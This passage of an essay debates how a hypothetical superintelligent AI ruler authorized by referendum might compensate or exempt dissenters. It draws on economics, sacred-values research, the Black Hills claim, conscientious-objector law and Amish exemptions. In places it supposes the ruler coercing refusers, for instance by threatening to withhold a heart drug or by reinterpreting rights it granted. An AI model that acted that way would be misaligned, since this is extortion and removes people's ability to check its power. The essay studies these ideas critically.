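| Her life if the ruler had never been authorized | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| The life of a neighbour who accepted | 75 | 60 | 15 |

A dissenter's present life is easiest to compare with her earlier one, because people can remember or look up how they lived. But this comparison credits the ruler with all progress since the referendum, including progress that would have happened anyway. That becomes less reasonable every year, and children born under the ruler have no earlier life to compare with.

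If Ruth's compensation is set by comparing her with her neighbour, she is compensated for her objection itself. He could complain that he is paying for her attitude, as if she had demanded champagne because water made her miserable. She could reply that she isn't asking him to indulge a taste, because he gave the ruler permission to govern him and she did not. Still, the comparison is a better measure of the inequality between them than of what the referendum did to her.

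The best comparison is with the life Ruth would have had if the ruler had never been authorized, because she objects to its authorization. This comparison is also the hardest to make. After thirty years, nobody could observe what human governments would have achieved, and the most capable forecaster would be the ruler, which would be estimating what it owed her. Even if its estimate were honest, Ruth would have to trust the institution she rejected.

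### Payments that are only possible

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change passes a weaker test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they don't pay. (Calabresi and Melamed describe a test of this kind but call it Pareto optimality.) If the town seized the land for its park and paid nothing, the change would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the citizens would gain $10 million and the owners would lose $8 million. The seizure would be a Pareto improvement only if each owner received at least $8,000.

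If some sum would compensate each refuser, a ruler that cured most diseases would easily pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners would gain enough to pay them all. But it is no comfort to Ruth that other people could have compensated her but didn't. If no sum would make up for her loss, the ruler fails even this weaker test, however much the winners gain.

An advocate could avoid this result by asking how much Ruth would pay to be free of the ruler, instead of how much she would accept to be ruled. She can't pay more than she owns, so her objection would have a modest price. But this assumes that she has to buy her freedom from the majority. Calabresi and Melamed point out that what people will pay for something depends partly on their wealth, and that giving someone an entitlement makes her wealthier. So the calculation can't settle who had the entitlement to begin with.

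### When offering money makes things worse

Some people become more opposed to a compromise when offered money for it. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this on 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees as moral absolutists because they also said that no benefit to their people could justify such a trade.

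The researchers randomly divided each sample into three groups and described hypothetical peace deals. One group of students, for example, considered a deal in which Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in return for a state. Another considered the same deal plus $1,000 a year for each Palestinian family for ten years. The last version included no money, but Israel would formally give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

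People who were not absolutists opposed the deals less when the deals included an extra benefit, as economists would expect. Absolutists reacted with more anger, disgust and support for violent opposition, even when the benefit wasn't money. One version promised settlers a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, which is close to what a benevolent ruler would offer people who refuse its rule.

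Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, roughly halving the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust. They didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work. Ginges and colleagues conclude that people with sacred values may not weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. If that is true of some refusers, the majority might do better to acknowledge publicly that these refusers never consented, and that no payment counts as consent, than to raise its offer.

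These were answers about imaginary deals between enemies, so they are limited evidence about Ruth and her neighbours. The later evidence is mixed:

- Atran said that work with Ginges and Medin had found the same effect among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, according to The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). It appeared even on issues that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. This extends the finding to other conflicts, but it comes from the same researchers.
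- *The price of your soul* used real money. *The price of your soul* reports an auction in which participants could earn up to $100 for each personal value they agreed to sign away. Most people didn't sell all of theirs, and the most common responses were to ask for one dollar or to refuse to sell. Signing a document did not oblige anyone to act on it, however.
- Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, object that most research on deference to sacred values has used low stakes. They argue that deference must decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can write a blank cheque for every sacred cause.
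- A 2016 survey in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2016) found that at least a quarter of opponents of a permanent settlement on each side might change their minds with the right incentives. This is compatible with the 2007 results, since opponents who were not absolutists did respond to incentives.

Suspicion could also explain why money backfires. In an experiment in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, a stranger offered people a cookie. About 39% ate it when it was free, but only 21% did when the stranger offered them $2 to eat it. People apparently suspected a hidden catch. A ruler's long record of honesty could reduce such suspicion, but it could not remove a moral objection to selling. Suspicion alone doesn't easily explain why the absolutists and the other participants reacted in opposite ways to the same offers.

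### The Black Hills

The Sioux have refused compensation where the stakes were far higher than any experiment could offer. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota, which a treaty had guaranteed to them. A federal court later ruled the taking illegal, valued the land at $17.1 million as of 1877, and added $88 million in interest. The Supreme Court upheld the award by eight votes to one in 1980, as Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* recounts. That page calls the interest compound, but $88 million is 5% simple interest over 103 years. Compound interest would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion. The government's own courts chose the formula, which affected the total much more than the value of the land did.

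The tribes never took the money. They say the land was never for sale and that accepting payment would amount to selling it, according to PBS (2011). Ross Swimmer, a former federal official who oversaw the fund, said, "They didn't want the money. They wanted the Black Hills." The government has invested the award on the tribes' behalf ever since.

Nobody outside the government and the tribes knows exactly how large the fund is. PBS put it well above $1 billion in 2011, and Teaching American History gives more than $2 billion without citing a source. Nauman reports in *Black Hills still not for sale* that the Oglala Sioux opposed a CNN journalist's request to the Interior Department for the balance, arguing that publishing it would help people pressure the tribes to distribute the money. Their president, Frank Star Comes Out, rejected any sale but said the tribes would be open to discussing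 other ways of resolving the claim.

Not every member agrees. *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed* (Red Lodge, 2011) describes a suit that 19 members of eight Sioux tribes brought in 2009 to have the money distributed. A court dismissed it. When a community refuses on principle, it also refuses for members who would rather be paid, some of whom may be poor. The valley of four thousand would have the same problem if the ruler offered compensation to the community as a whole. Paying individuals would respect those who wanted the money, but it could break up the community one household at a time.

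The tribes are still asking for land. Perez (2026) reports in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* that all nine tribal nations in the state voted in June 2026 to develop legislation that would return federal land in the Black Hills. Supporters also want to protect the area from mining and water pollution, according to Rooney (2026) in *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*. Congress could give much of the land back because the federal government still owns it, but a majority that had installed a permanent ruler might have nothing comparable to return.

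The Sioux case is good evidence that people can turn down very large sums for decades, even when many of them are poor. It doesn't show that every refuser would. The Sioux were also defending a particular place with a long history, while freedom from rule by an AI became a political issue only recently.

### When everyone is rich

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Eric Drexler argues that enormous growth would make it foolish to fight over shares. In his example, two parties start with half a unit of resources each. If the total grows by 50% and one party grabs nine-tenths of it, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other party has 100, two hundred times what it started with. Drexler also assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to its owner, so grabbing a larger share gains too little to justify the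 risk of conflict. He concludes that the best course is to offer everyone a share they find reasonably fair.

Drexler's argument suggests that compensating people who refuse a ruler would be cheap, though Drexler does not discuss it. Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth and total wealth grows a thousandfold. If a fraction *r* of people refuse and each receives *m* times an ordinary share, everyone else ends up with 1,000/(1 + *r*(*m* − 1)) times their original wealth. If 6% refuse and get double shares, the others end up 943 times richer instead of 1,000 times. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare, as Drexler assumes, they lose less than 1% of their welfare gain. Giving refusers ten shares each would leave the others 649 times richer and reduce their welfare gain by about 6%.

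A double share would also tempt people to pretend to refuse. If half the population did so, the others would still be 667 times richer, but the ruler would be paying many people for an objection they didn't have. Equal payments to everyone avoid this problem. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for universal redistribution once AI produces most wealth. Such schemes might prevent poverty, but a payment that Ruth's neighbour also receives can't make up for a loss that only she suffers.

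Abundance makes compensation easier to pay but also less valuable to the person who receives it. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the written version of Drexler's argument on AI Prospects, notes that most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million. If Ruth is already a thousand times richer, a second share may mean almost nothing to her. Some desires can also be fully satisfied, and once hers are, more money won't make up for even a small loss.

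The written version also defines a good outcome as one where almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. Refusers could be the exceptions that "almost" allows for. Even if they aren't, the definition compares their position with today's, and Ruth got nothing under that comparison. The article also accepts that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" however rich everyone becomes.

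Bargaining might get Ruth something she wants more than money. Forethought argues that groups with different values can gain a great deal by trading, because each can give up what it cares about least. The majority wants cures and peace, and probably cares little about who runs a school in the valley, so the valley may be able to keep its school without anyone giving up much. Trade works much less well when both sides care about the same thing but want it settled differently. Forethought's example is two people who agree that worship matters but worship different gods. A conscientious refuser can probably reach a deal if he only wants to avoid taking part himself, but if he thinks no machine should rule anybody, the majority can't give him what he wants without giving up the ruler.

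Threats can make a bad bargain look voluntary. If the ruler threatened to withhold a heart drug unless Ruth accepted its authority, she might agree and be glad to have the drug. But she would be better off only compared with being denied the drug, a risk the ruler created by threatening her. Forethought warns that extortion of this kind could destroy much of the value of trade.

People could also agree on terms before the referendum. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such early deals to insurance, which people can buy only while they don't know whose house will burn down. Before the vote, many people would not know whether they would come to hate being ruled, so they might all agree to provide generously for those who did. Forethought would require people to show that they understood the deal, limit how much of their future resources they could stake,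 and let them void deals that were clearly misconceived. Anyone who signed would be making a real sale instead of undergoing a compulsory purchase, but the purchase would still be compulsory for Ruth if she never signed.

### What money cannot replace

Money can make up for many of Ruth's practical losses. If human doctors leave her town because almost everyone prefers the ruler's clinics, a large enough payment could bring one back. Money could also pay for human teachers, a newspaper with human editors, or a move to be near other refusers. These losses are serious, and a ruler that could easily make them good would have little excuse not to.

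Compensation can't make a dissenter subject only to human decisions again. The ruler would still decide whether her doctor may practise and what her newspaper may print. Money also can't give her a share in making the laws or a way to remove whoever makes them, and she would keep it only as long as the ruler let her.

An advocate could answer that people often accept money for irreplaceable losses. Courts award damages for a lost leg, although hardly anyone would sell a leg at that price, and the victim is better off with the money than without it. That is a good reason to pay Ruth even if the payment can't make her whole, but a poor reason to think the payment makes it permissible to rule her. Calabresi and Melamed explain that the law uses damages for accidents because drivers can't negotiate beforehand with everyone they might hit. The majority knows who has refused and can negotiate with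 them. A driver also can't give back the leg, whereas the ruler takes Ruth's independence again each day and could return at least some of it by exempting her from rules that work without her obedience.

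## Exemption for individuals: conscientious objection and alternative service

An exemption releases some people from a rule that still binds everyone else. Governments have more practice with exemptions from military service than with any other kind. The procedure begins when a man claims that his conscience forbids him to fight. Officials decide whether his belief qualifies and whether he really holds it. If satisfied, they release him from the army and usually assign him civilian work, called alternative service. Some men refuse that work too, and the government must punish them or let them go. A superintelligent ruler could copy this procedure for people like Ruth, but parts of it make sense only for a government that needs soldiers.

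### Which beliefs qualify

During the Vietnam War, American law exempted men whose "religious training and belief" made them oppose "participation in war in any form". Daniel Seeger's draft board turned him down because he left open whether a Supreme Being exists. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him in *United States v. Seeger* (1965). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's article on the case describes the ruling as a move away from requiring belief in a single Supreme Being. The test was whether a sincere belief had the same place in his life that God has in a religious objector's.

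Elliott Welsh went further and denied that his views were religious. An appeals court agreed that he held them as strongly as religious people hold theirs, but upheld his conviction because they weren't religious enough. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Welsh v. United States* (1970), so deep moral or ethical belief could qualify too. By that standard, an atheist who thinks it wrong for a machine to rule human beings has as good a claim as a monk with the same view.

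Guy Gillette would have fought to defend the United States but thought the war in Vietnam was unjust. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in 1971. According to Haile (2019), the justices read the exemption for people opposed to "war in any form" as excluding anyone who objects only to a particular war. They also worried that officials could not judge such claims fairly, because objections to one war depend on politics and can change with events. Germany's Constitutional Court had earlier made the same distinction, according to *Dodging the Draft*, a commentary on German service law. In Muhammad Ali's case, *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the resulting tests: an objector must oppose all war, do so on religious grounds, broadly defined, and be sincere.

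Most people who refuse the ruler still accept human governments, so in that respect they are selective objectors. Whether they would fail a test like Gillette's depends on what they object to. Someone who refuses because the ruler closed her local hospital objects to a policy, and a better policy might change her mind. Someone who believes that no machine may govern people, however well, objects to a whole kind of rule. This objection is closer to a pacifist's than to Gillette's, and officials could judge it without deciding whether the ruler's policies are good.

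Gillette's exclusion is hard to defend morally, though. A man who thinks a particular war is murder has as much reason not to fight in it as a pacifist. The best argument for excluding him is administrative, and it would be weaker if the ruler could examine millions of complicated claims consistently.

### Testing sincerity

Officials can't observe applicants' consciences, so they rely largely on what applicants write about themselves. Germany has recently received thousands of such accounts. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Wehrdienstes* (2025), in force since January 2026, keeps military service voluntary unless parliament passes another law to restore conscription. Men born in 2008 or later must already answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve. Objectors must submit a curriculum vitae and a detailed personal account of their reasons. They must also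 cooperate with the army to be exempted, because officials must reject any objector who refuses its medical examination.

*Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026), in the Berlin newspaper taz, reports 16,869 applications for conscientious objector status in Germany from January to October 2026, compared with 3,879 in all of 2025 and 2,249 in 2024. *Germany sees surge in conscientious objectors amid new conscription law* (Schad, 2026) gives 2,656 for the first quarter. More than 9,000 arrived between July and September. Experts quoted in taz attribute the rise mainly to the security situation and the threat from Russia. Since nobody faces conscription yet, many applicants are presumably taking precautions.

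German officials rarely decide that an applicant is insincere. According to the Bundesregierung's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to parliament, they recognized 2,075 objectors in 2025 and rejected 816 applications as inadmissible, but only three because of their content. Applicants lodged 376 appeals, of which 13 succeeded. They also filed 106 lawsuits. Courts had ruled on three of these by May 2026, all against the applicant. The Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung des Wehrdienst-Modernisierungsgesetzes im ersten Quartal 2026* (2026) gives a higher total of about 1,050 rejections for 2025 but does not break them down by reason.

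The procedure seems to select people who can produce a personal statement more than it detects liars. Schmedding's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman for the responsible office as saying that template letters from the internet do not meet the requirements. Jens Lattke, a Protestant church adviser, warned that officials send back reasons written by AI. He added that nobody can expect an 18-year-old to have a real idea of what it means to kill someone. A sincere teenager may therefore write a vaguer and less moving statement than a well-read pretender. Legal Tribune Online's *Neues Wehrdienstgesetz* (2026) notes that the applicant bears the burden of proof, and that 233 recognized objectors had withdrawn their objections by the end of April. Some of them may have been insincere, but others may have changed their minds.

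A refuser who did not want the ruler to judge her conscience might accept human examiners. The ruler could also believe almost everyone who writes a few honest pages, roughly as Germany does. That may work less well when an exemption is worth more, as it was during the Vietnam War, when it could spare a man a real risk of death. By 1972, American boards were granting over 130 exemptions for every 100 men drafted, according to Quaker Voice. The ratio was high partly because the army was drafting far fewer men by then.

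### Substitute work, and men who refused it

Britain introduced conscription in 1916. Local tribunals could exempt an objector from combat only, from military service on condition that he did useful civilian work, or from any service at all. About 16,000 men objected, but tribunals rarely granted complete exemption. Roughly 6,000 objectors went to prison at least once, usually for disobeying military orders after a tribunal had refused the exemption they requested. Military courts in France sentenced 35 of them to death in 1916, but the army commuted every sentence to ten years' penal servitude.

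Later that year, the government offered imprisoned objectors civilian work instead, such as quarrying and building roads, and more than 4,000 men accepted. Between about 1,000 and 1,500 others, depending on how historians count, became known as absolutists because they would accept no conditions. Many believed that any work assigned under conscription would help the government run both conscription and the war. The army could not make an absolutist serve. When he finished his sentence, an officer ordered him to put on a uniform, he refused, and another court martial sent him back to prison.

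In the Second World War, the United States assigned about 12,000 objectors to Civilian Public Service. They fought forest fires, planted trees and cared for patients in mental hospitals, mostly without wages. Mennonite, Quaker and Brethren churches paid much of the cost of their camps. Thirty-six objectors volunteered for a University of Minnesota experiment in which researchers half-starved them for six months to learn how to help famine victims recover. About 6,000 other objectors went to prison, most of them Jehovah's Witnesses, who generally wanted the exemption given to ministers of religion.

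Governments have occasionally exempted people who also refused alternative service. Starting in 1987, Finland excused Jehovah's Witnesses from both military and civilian service. In 2018, an appeals court in Helsinki acquitted a non-religious man who had refused both, ruling that it was discriminatory to jail him for what Jehovah's Witnesses could do freely. Parliament responded by ending the Witnesses' exemption in 2019 rather than extending it to everyone with equally deep objections. Finland had a reason to fear a larger exemption because it needed conscripts, and a ruler without an army might not share that reason.

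### South Korea's thirty-six months

South Korea imprisoned more than 19,000 objectors between the early 1950s and 2018, nearly all of them Jehovah's Witnesses. In later years the usual sentence was 18 months, just long enough that a man could not be called up again. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament had to provide an alternative to military service. Since October 2020, objectors have been able to do 36 months of alternative service in prisons, where they live, cook, clean and help run the facilities.

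Ordinary soldiers serve 18 months, half as long as objectors. Defenders of the 36-month term say that a shorter one would attract men who just want an easier life, and that soldiers face harder conditions and more danger. Critics such as Amnesty International call the arrangement an alternative punishment. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024 by five votes to four.

*Military duty alternative revives for large conglomerates after 14 years amid AI* (Park, 2026) describes a South Korean programme that lets science and engineering graduates spend three years at research sites instead of 18 to 21 months in the military. Objectors therefore aren't the only people whose alternative service lasts 36 months, but they spend it living and working in a prison, while the graduates do work in their own field that will help their careers.

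The argument about pretenders suggests roughly how long the alternative should be. Suppose a month in the army causes a man 10 units of hardship and a month of prison work causes him 8. Eighteen months would then mean 180 units in the army or 144 in prison work, so a man with no moral objection would choose the prison work if both lasted 18 months. He would choose the army if the prison work lasted longer than 22.5 months. At 36 months, a sincere objector bears 288 units, and most of the extra 18 months does nothing to deter pretenders. A 36-month term is just long enough to deter them only if a month in the army is twice as bad as a month of prison work, which is possible in a war but harder to believe in peacetime.

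Under Germany's constitution, alternative service may not last longer than military service, according to the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages. The Constitutional Court nevertheless allowed 20 months of civilian service in 1985, when military service lasted 15, because former soldiers could also be called back for exercises. In 2017, however, the European Court of Human Rights found that Armenia had violated the rights of four Jehovah's Witnesses who had refused both military service and an alternative that lasted 42 months, instead of the 24 required of soldiers, and was partly supervised by the military.

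The gap in length between military and alternative service in South Korea may soon grow. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) reports a proposal to cut ordinary service from 18 months to 10. If alternative service stayed at 36 months, objectors would serve 3.6 times as long as conscripts. Some South Koreans already refuse alternative service as well as military service. Berria's *Bake nahia ere zigortu egiten da Hego Korean* (2026) profiles Kim Min-hyung, a 28-year-old who has publicly refused both.

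### A human right with a wartime gap

For decades, European human rights law let each state decide whether to recognize objectors. Strasbourg Observers (2011), a blog on the European Court, traces this position to the case of Grandrath, a Jehovah's Witness whom West Germany punished for refusing even civilian service. He complained to the European Commission of Human Rights in the 1960s and lost.

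Vahan Bayatyan, also a Jehovah's Witness, spent about ten months in an Armenian jail in 2002 and 2003. He was willing to do civilian service in place of military service, but Armenia had no such option at the time. In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), 16 of 17 judges at the European Court of Human Rights found that jailing him violated his freedom of conscience. They changed the court's earlier position partly because most member states had by then recognized objectors in law and practice, according to ICLRS, a centre for the study of law and religion. A judgment the following year confirmed that a state violates this right if it conscripts a sincere objector without offering a civilian alternative, according to Law and Pluralism's *Tsaturyan v. Armenia*.

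European objectors gained their right partly because the judges considered other states' practice, and dozens of governments had already shown that they could defend themselves without forcing objectors to fight. People who refuse a worldwide ruler could not make the same argument, because there would be no other governments to compare that ruler with.

The right is also least secure when governments most want soldiers. Ukraine's constitution allows alternative service on religious grounds, but the authorities stopped making it available after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2024, Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld a three-year prison sentence for Dmytro Zelinsky, a Seventh-day Adventist who had asked for alternative service. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, concluded in 2025 that a state may not abolish conscientious objection altogether, even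 in wartime. Ukraine has the strongest reason a government could have for suspending alternative service, since it is defending itself against an invader and lacks soldiers, but a competent ruler that keeps the peace could not give that reason.

Some governments do not recognize a right to conscientious objection even in peacetime. The Frankfurter Rundschau (2026) reports that Turkey sentenced four objectors to prison in 2025. It also reports that more than 6,300 Russian men of military age applied for asylum in Germany in the first three years of the war, and that 349 of them, fewer than 6%, received asylum or some other protection. That protection depends on a second country, and under a worldwide ruler refusers would have no other country to go to.

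### Why exempt anyone?

Exemption protects a person's integrity. Most laws that people dislike take their money or inconvenience them, but a pacifist who has to shoot someone becomes a murderer in his own eyes, and may have to live with that for the rest of his life. This is a good argument for excusing people from acts they think gravely wrong, and it doesn't require anyone else to share their view. The argument is weaker for things that others do to them, because a pacifist protected by armed police hasn't used a weapon himself, even if he is unhappy about the protection.

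Forcing people is also often futile. The British army got no work out of the absolutists, and South Korea paid to imprison thousands of men it could have employed in hospitals. But this argument would not help someone who gave in under pressure, even though forcing her might damage her integrity more than prison damaged the integrity of those who refused. It would also help refusers less against a superintelligent ruler, which might be able to persuade or pressure nearly anyone into complying.

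The main complaint against exemption comes from those who serve. Suppose an army picks 1,000 conscripts by lot from 10,000 eligible men, a method the new German law allows if there are more suitable men than the army needs. Exempting 500 objectors raises every other man's chance of serving from 10% to about 10.5%, and on average 50 men serve in an objector's place. If one conscript in 50 dies, one man will probably die in an objector's place.

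Alternative service answers part of this complaint, because the objector also gives up his time and may do dangerous work, as some men in Civilian Public Service did, but it can't bring back the man who died. Another reply is that an unwilling pacifist would have been little use at the front, so forcing him there would protect his comrades less than the arithmetic suggests. That is true of a man who would never fire, but one willing to drive a supply truck would still have been useful. The most convincing reply is that a society may share some risk to avoid forcing people to kill. This works when objectors are few and the danger is moderate, but it is much harder to accept in a country that might lose a war for lack of soldiers.

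If the ruler needed no human soldiers, exempting people from military service would endanger nobody else. Tomas's refusal to file symptom reports likewise endangered nobody as long as enough other households filed theirs.

### What a ruler could exempt people from

Conscription demands that people take part, whereas a superintelligent ruler may demand mainly that they submit, since it could do most of the work itself. Exempting someone from taking part can leave everyone else unaffected. It is harder to exempt someone from submitting, because that usually limits what the ruler may do when two people disagree or one endangers another.

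| What the ruler asks of a refuser | Could it exempt her? | What she would still face |
|---|---|---|
| Work or weekly reports | Yes | Compulsion if too few people help in an emergency |
| Taxes | Yes; she could fund human-run services instead | Its decision about which services count |
| An oath of allegiance | Yes | Its rule, without having to endorse it |
| Accepting its verdict in a dispute | Only if the other side agrees to a human judge | Its courts, if the other side does not |
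| Not injuring or infecting people | No | Force if she puts others in danger |

The arrangements in the first three rows give the conscientious refuser nearly everything he asks for. They do little for the independent or the valley of four thousand, because even the most generous military exemption only releases a man from fighting. It does not let him set up his own court or decide whom the police may arrest.

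It is unclear what alternative service would match the burden on everyone else. A conscript loses a year or two, so officials can ask an objector for a similar amount of time. If the ruler needs everyone to spend four hours a month on symptom reports, an objector could spend those hours working in a kitchen run by people. But if the ruler needs no human work, others carry no burden for an objector to match. Making an objector sweep streets that machines already keep clean would punish her for her belief without helping her neighbours.

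A ruler might assign the work anyway, to discourage people from pretending to object. That makes sense for an army, because it has to replace every pretender. But if exemptions burden nobody, insincere claims don't matter, and the ruler can do without the substitute work and the test of conscience. Taxes are an exception as long as people still pay for scarce land or energy. A refuser who redirected her taxes to a human-run clinic would still pay as much as her neighbours, so a pretender would gain little.

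### Refusers who will not apply

Some refusers would reject even an exemption that required nothing in return, because applying for it would mean asking the ruler's permission, and they deny that the ruler has the authority to give it. The British absolutists objected on similar grounds to accepting civilian work as a condition of staying out of the army.

A superintelligent ruler could do more to meet this objection than Britain did. It could treat silence as refusal, so that someone who ignored two requests for a report never received a third. Britain could not release every man who ignored his call-up papers, because it needed an army and many who just wanted to stay home would have ignored them too. If the ruler doesn't need the reports, it could let people ignore them without having to give a reason, sign a form, attend a hearing or do substitute work.

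Setting the limit before the referendum, as a right the ruler never had the power to take away, would also help. Germany's constitution treats refusal to bear arms this way. According to Legal Tribune Online, officials may check whether an objection is sincere but may not bargain over the right itself. A refuser who relies on such a limit need not treat her exemption as a favor, because the ruler never had authority over the matter.

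That answers her objection to asking permission, but not her objection to being under the ruler's power. If the ruler has final authority, it also decides how far the right extends, and it could reinterpret that limit after she has relied on it for twenty years. The British absolutists were eventually released, and Parliament let conscription lapse soon after the war. A refuser under a permanent ruler can't expect its power over her to end, even if it leaves her alone.

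## Exemption for communities: the Amish and the law

The valley of four thousand would gain little from exemptions for individuals, because its members want to run schools, courts and clinics together. American law already lets the Amish live partly by their own rules. The Amish are Christians who live mostly in rural settlements, travel by horse and buggy, and keep apart from the modern world because they think their faith requires it. They pay income and property taxes and accept the government's right to rule, so they are not refusers in the full sense. But they have asked for exemptions from laws on schooling, social insurance and vaccination, so judges and legislators have had to decide when a community deserves one.

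### Five dollars each

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after eighth grade, and a county court fined each father five dollars. They appealed and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Nine years earlier, the Court had protected a single worker who would not work on her Sabbath. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* points out that the 1972 ruling exempted the young people of an entire religion.

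The fathers accepted elementary school because their children needed to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success, and because it took teenagers away from the community when they should be learning farm and household work and deciding whether to join the church.

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a state may override a sincere religious practice only for an interest "of the highest order" that it can't serve in another way. Wisconsin conceded that the fathers were sincere, so Burger asked how much the law harmed their religion. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish life, had testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Amish community. Wisconsin replied that schooling prepares people to be citizens and to support themselves. Burger agreed that these aims were important but doubted that one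 or two more years of school would do much to achieve them for children learning a trade at home. The Amish had supported themselves for centuries, and nobody knew of any Amish person in the county who had committed a crime, received public assistance or been out of work. He added that few other religious groups could make as strong a case.

Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, called the Amish record of law and order irrelevant, because a religion is a religion whatever crimes its members commit. He was right if the Court meant the exemption as a reward for good behaviour. But the record was also evidence about one of Wisconsin's reasons for requiring school until 16. If Amish adults who left school at 14 are nearly all working, the state doesn't need to keep Amish children in school for two more years to make them self-supporting. A new community has no such evidence to offer,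 even if its members would do just as well.

Douglas's main objection concerned the children. Foster's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (2009) quotes his complaint that the Court's opinions were "full of talk about the power of the parents" although children had constitutional interests of their own. Frieda Yoder had testified that she shared her father's objection to high school, so Douglas agreed that her father should win. Nobody had asked the other two children, and he would have sent their cases back so that a court could hear from them. Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents for their own conduct and had never claimed to be protecting children who wanted to attend. His reply was fair for the case before him, but it left open what a court should do for a child who did want to attend high school.

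### The social insurance bargain

Many Amish people also object to insurance. They believe that a church should look after its own members, and that paying a government to do so shows a lack of trust in God and one another. In 1961, tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who would not pay Social Security taxes. Congress offered a way out four years later in section 1402(g) of the tax code, which exempts self-employed people under these conditions:

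- The applicant belongs to a religious sect whose established teachings oppose accepting benefits from public or private insurance, and he shares that belief.
- He gives up all Social Security and Medicare benefits.
- The sect has provided for its dependent members for a substantial time, at a level that is reasonable given how its members live.
- The sect has existed continuously since December 31, 1950.

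The cutoff date stops people from inventing a religion to avoid the tax. The other conditions make the exemption a bargain between a government and a community. The applicant no longer pays the tax or collects benefits, and his church provides the support the government would have given him.

Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, wanted to extend this bargain to the Amish workers he employed. He neither paid the employer's share of the tax nor withheld his workers' share, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee*. The government billed him for more than $27,000. He paid the $91 owed for the first quarter of 1973 and sued for a refund. A unanimous Court ruled against him in 1982, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Lee*. Burger accepted that the tax burdened Lee's religion, but thought that a national insurance system could not work if everyone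 with a religious objection could opt out. He also wrote that exempting an employer would impose the employer's faith on the employees.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but not with Burger's worry about money. He pointed out that a wider exemption would probably have helped the system's finances, since Amish workers who stopped paying would also stop collecting. He was more concerned that judges would have to decide which religions deserved exemptions from which taxes. Congress made the issue less important in 1988 by extending the exemption to cases where employer and employee both belong to qualifying sects. There was thus little factual support for the objection that a wider exemption would break the system, at least for a small group that gave up its benefits.

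Burger's point about employees is better. Lee's workers were Amish, but an employer can also hire outsiders, who might want a pension. Similarly, a holdout community that employs outsiders would have no claim to withhold the ruler's safety rules from them, because those employees never refused the rules.

### Which conditions refusers could meet

American law has no single list of conditions for exempting a community, but the schooling and insurance exemptions together suggest five. Applying them to the valley is an inference.

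| Condition | How the Amish met it | Could the valley meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A long record | Centuries as a distinct church | Not if it formed after the referendum |
| A shared belief that shapes daily life | Faith governs their work, dress, worship and schooling | Partly; its members may agree only about the ruler |
| Giving up the benefits | They waive pensions and Medicare | Yes for courts and clinics; no for peace or freedom from epidemics |
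| Care for its own dependents | Church members help pay one another's hospital bills | Probably, for ordinary needs |
| Little effect on others' scheme | They are about one in 800 Americans | Yes, if the ruler needs few people's contributions |

The valley would have most trouble with the first condition. A strict version would exclude every community founded in response to the ruler, since a group can't have a long history of refusing something new. But the condition is meant to supply evidence, and a ruler could get that by exempting the valley for ten years, agreeing beforehand on a few measures, such as how many children can read and how many old people have someone to care for them, and renewing the exemption if the results were good enough. Refusers would dislike being on probation under a ruler they reject, but the valley would be in a better position than a new sect, which can never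 qualify under section 1402(g).

A community can also care for its dependents without being fully self-sufficient. When an Amish child needs heart surgery, her parents usually take her to an ordinary hospital and her church helps pay. The community relies on outside surgeons and drug companies, and on roads that other people maintain. A valley with its own clinic could set bones and deliver babies, but it couldn't develop a drug for a rare cancer. If human-run hospitals had disappeared elsewhere, it would have to let its sickest members use the ruler's hospitals or let them die. An arrangement like the Amish one would let it buy treatment when needed without accepting the ruler's authority over anything else.

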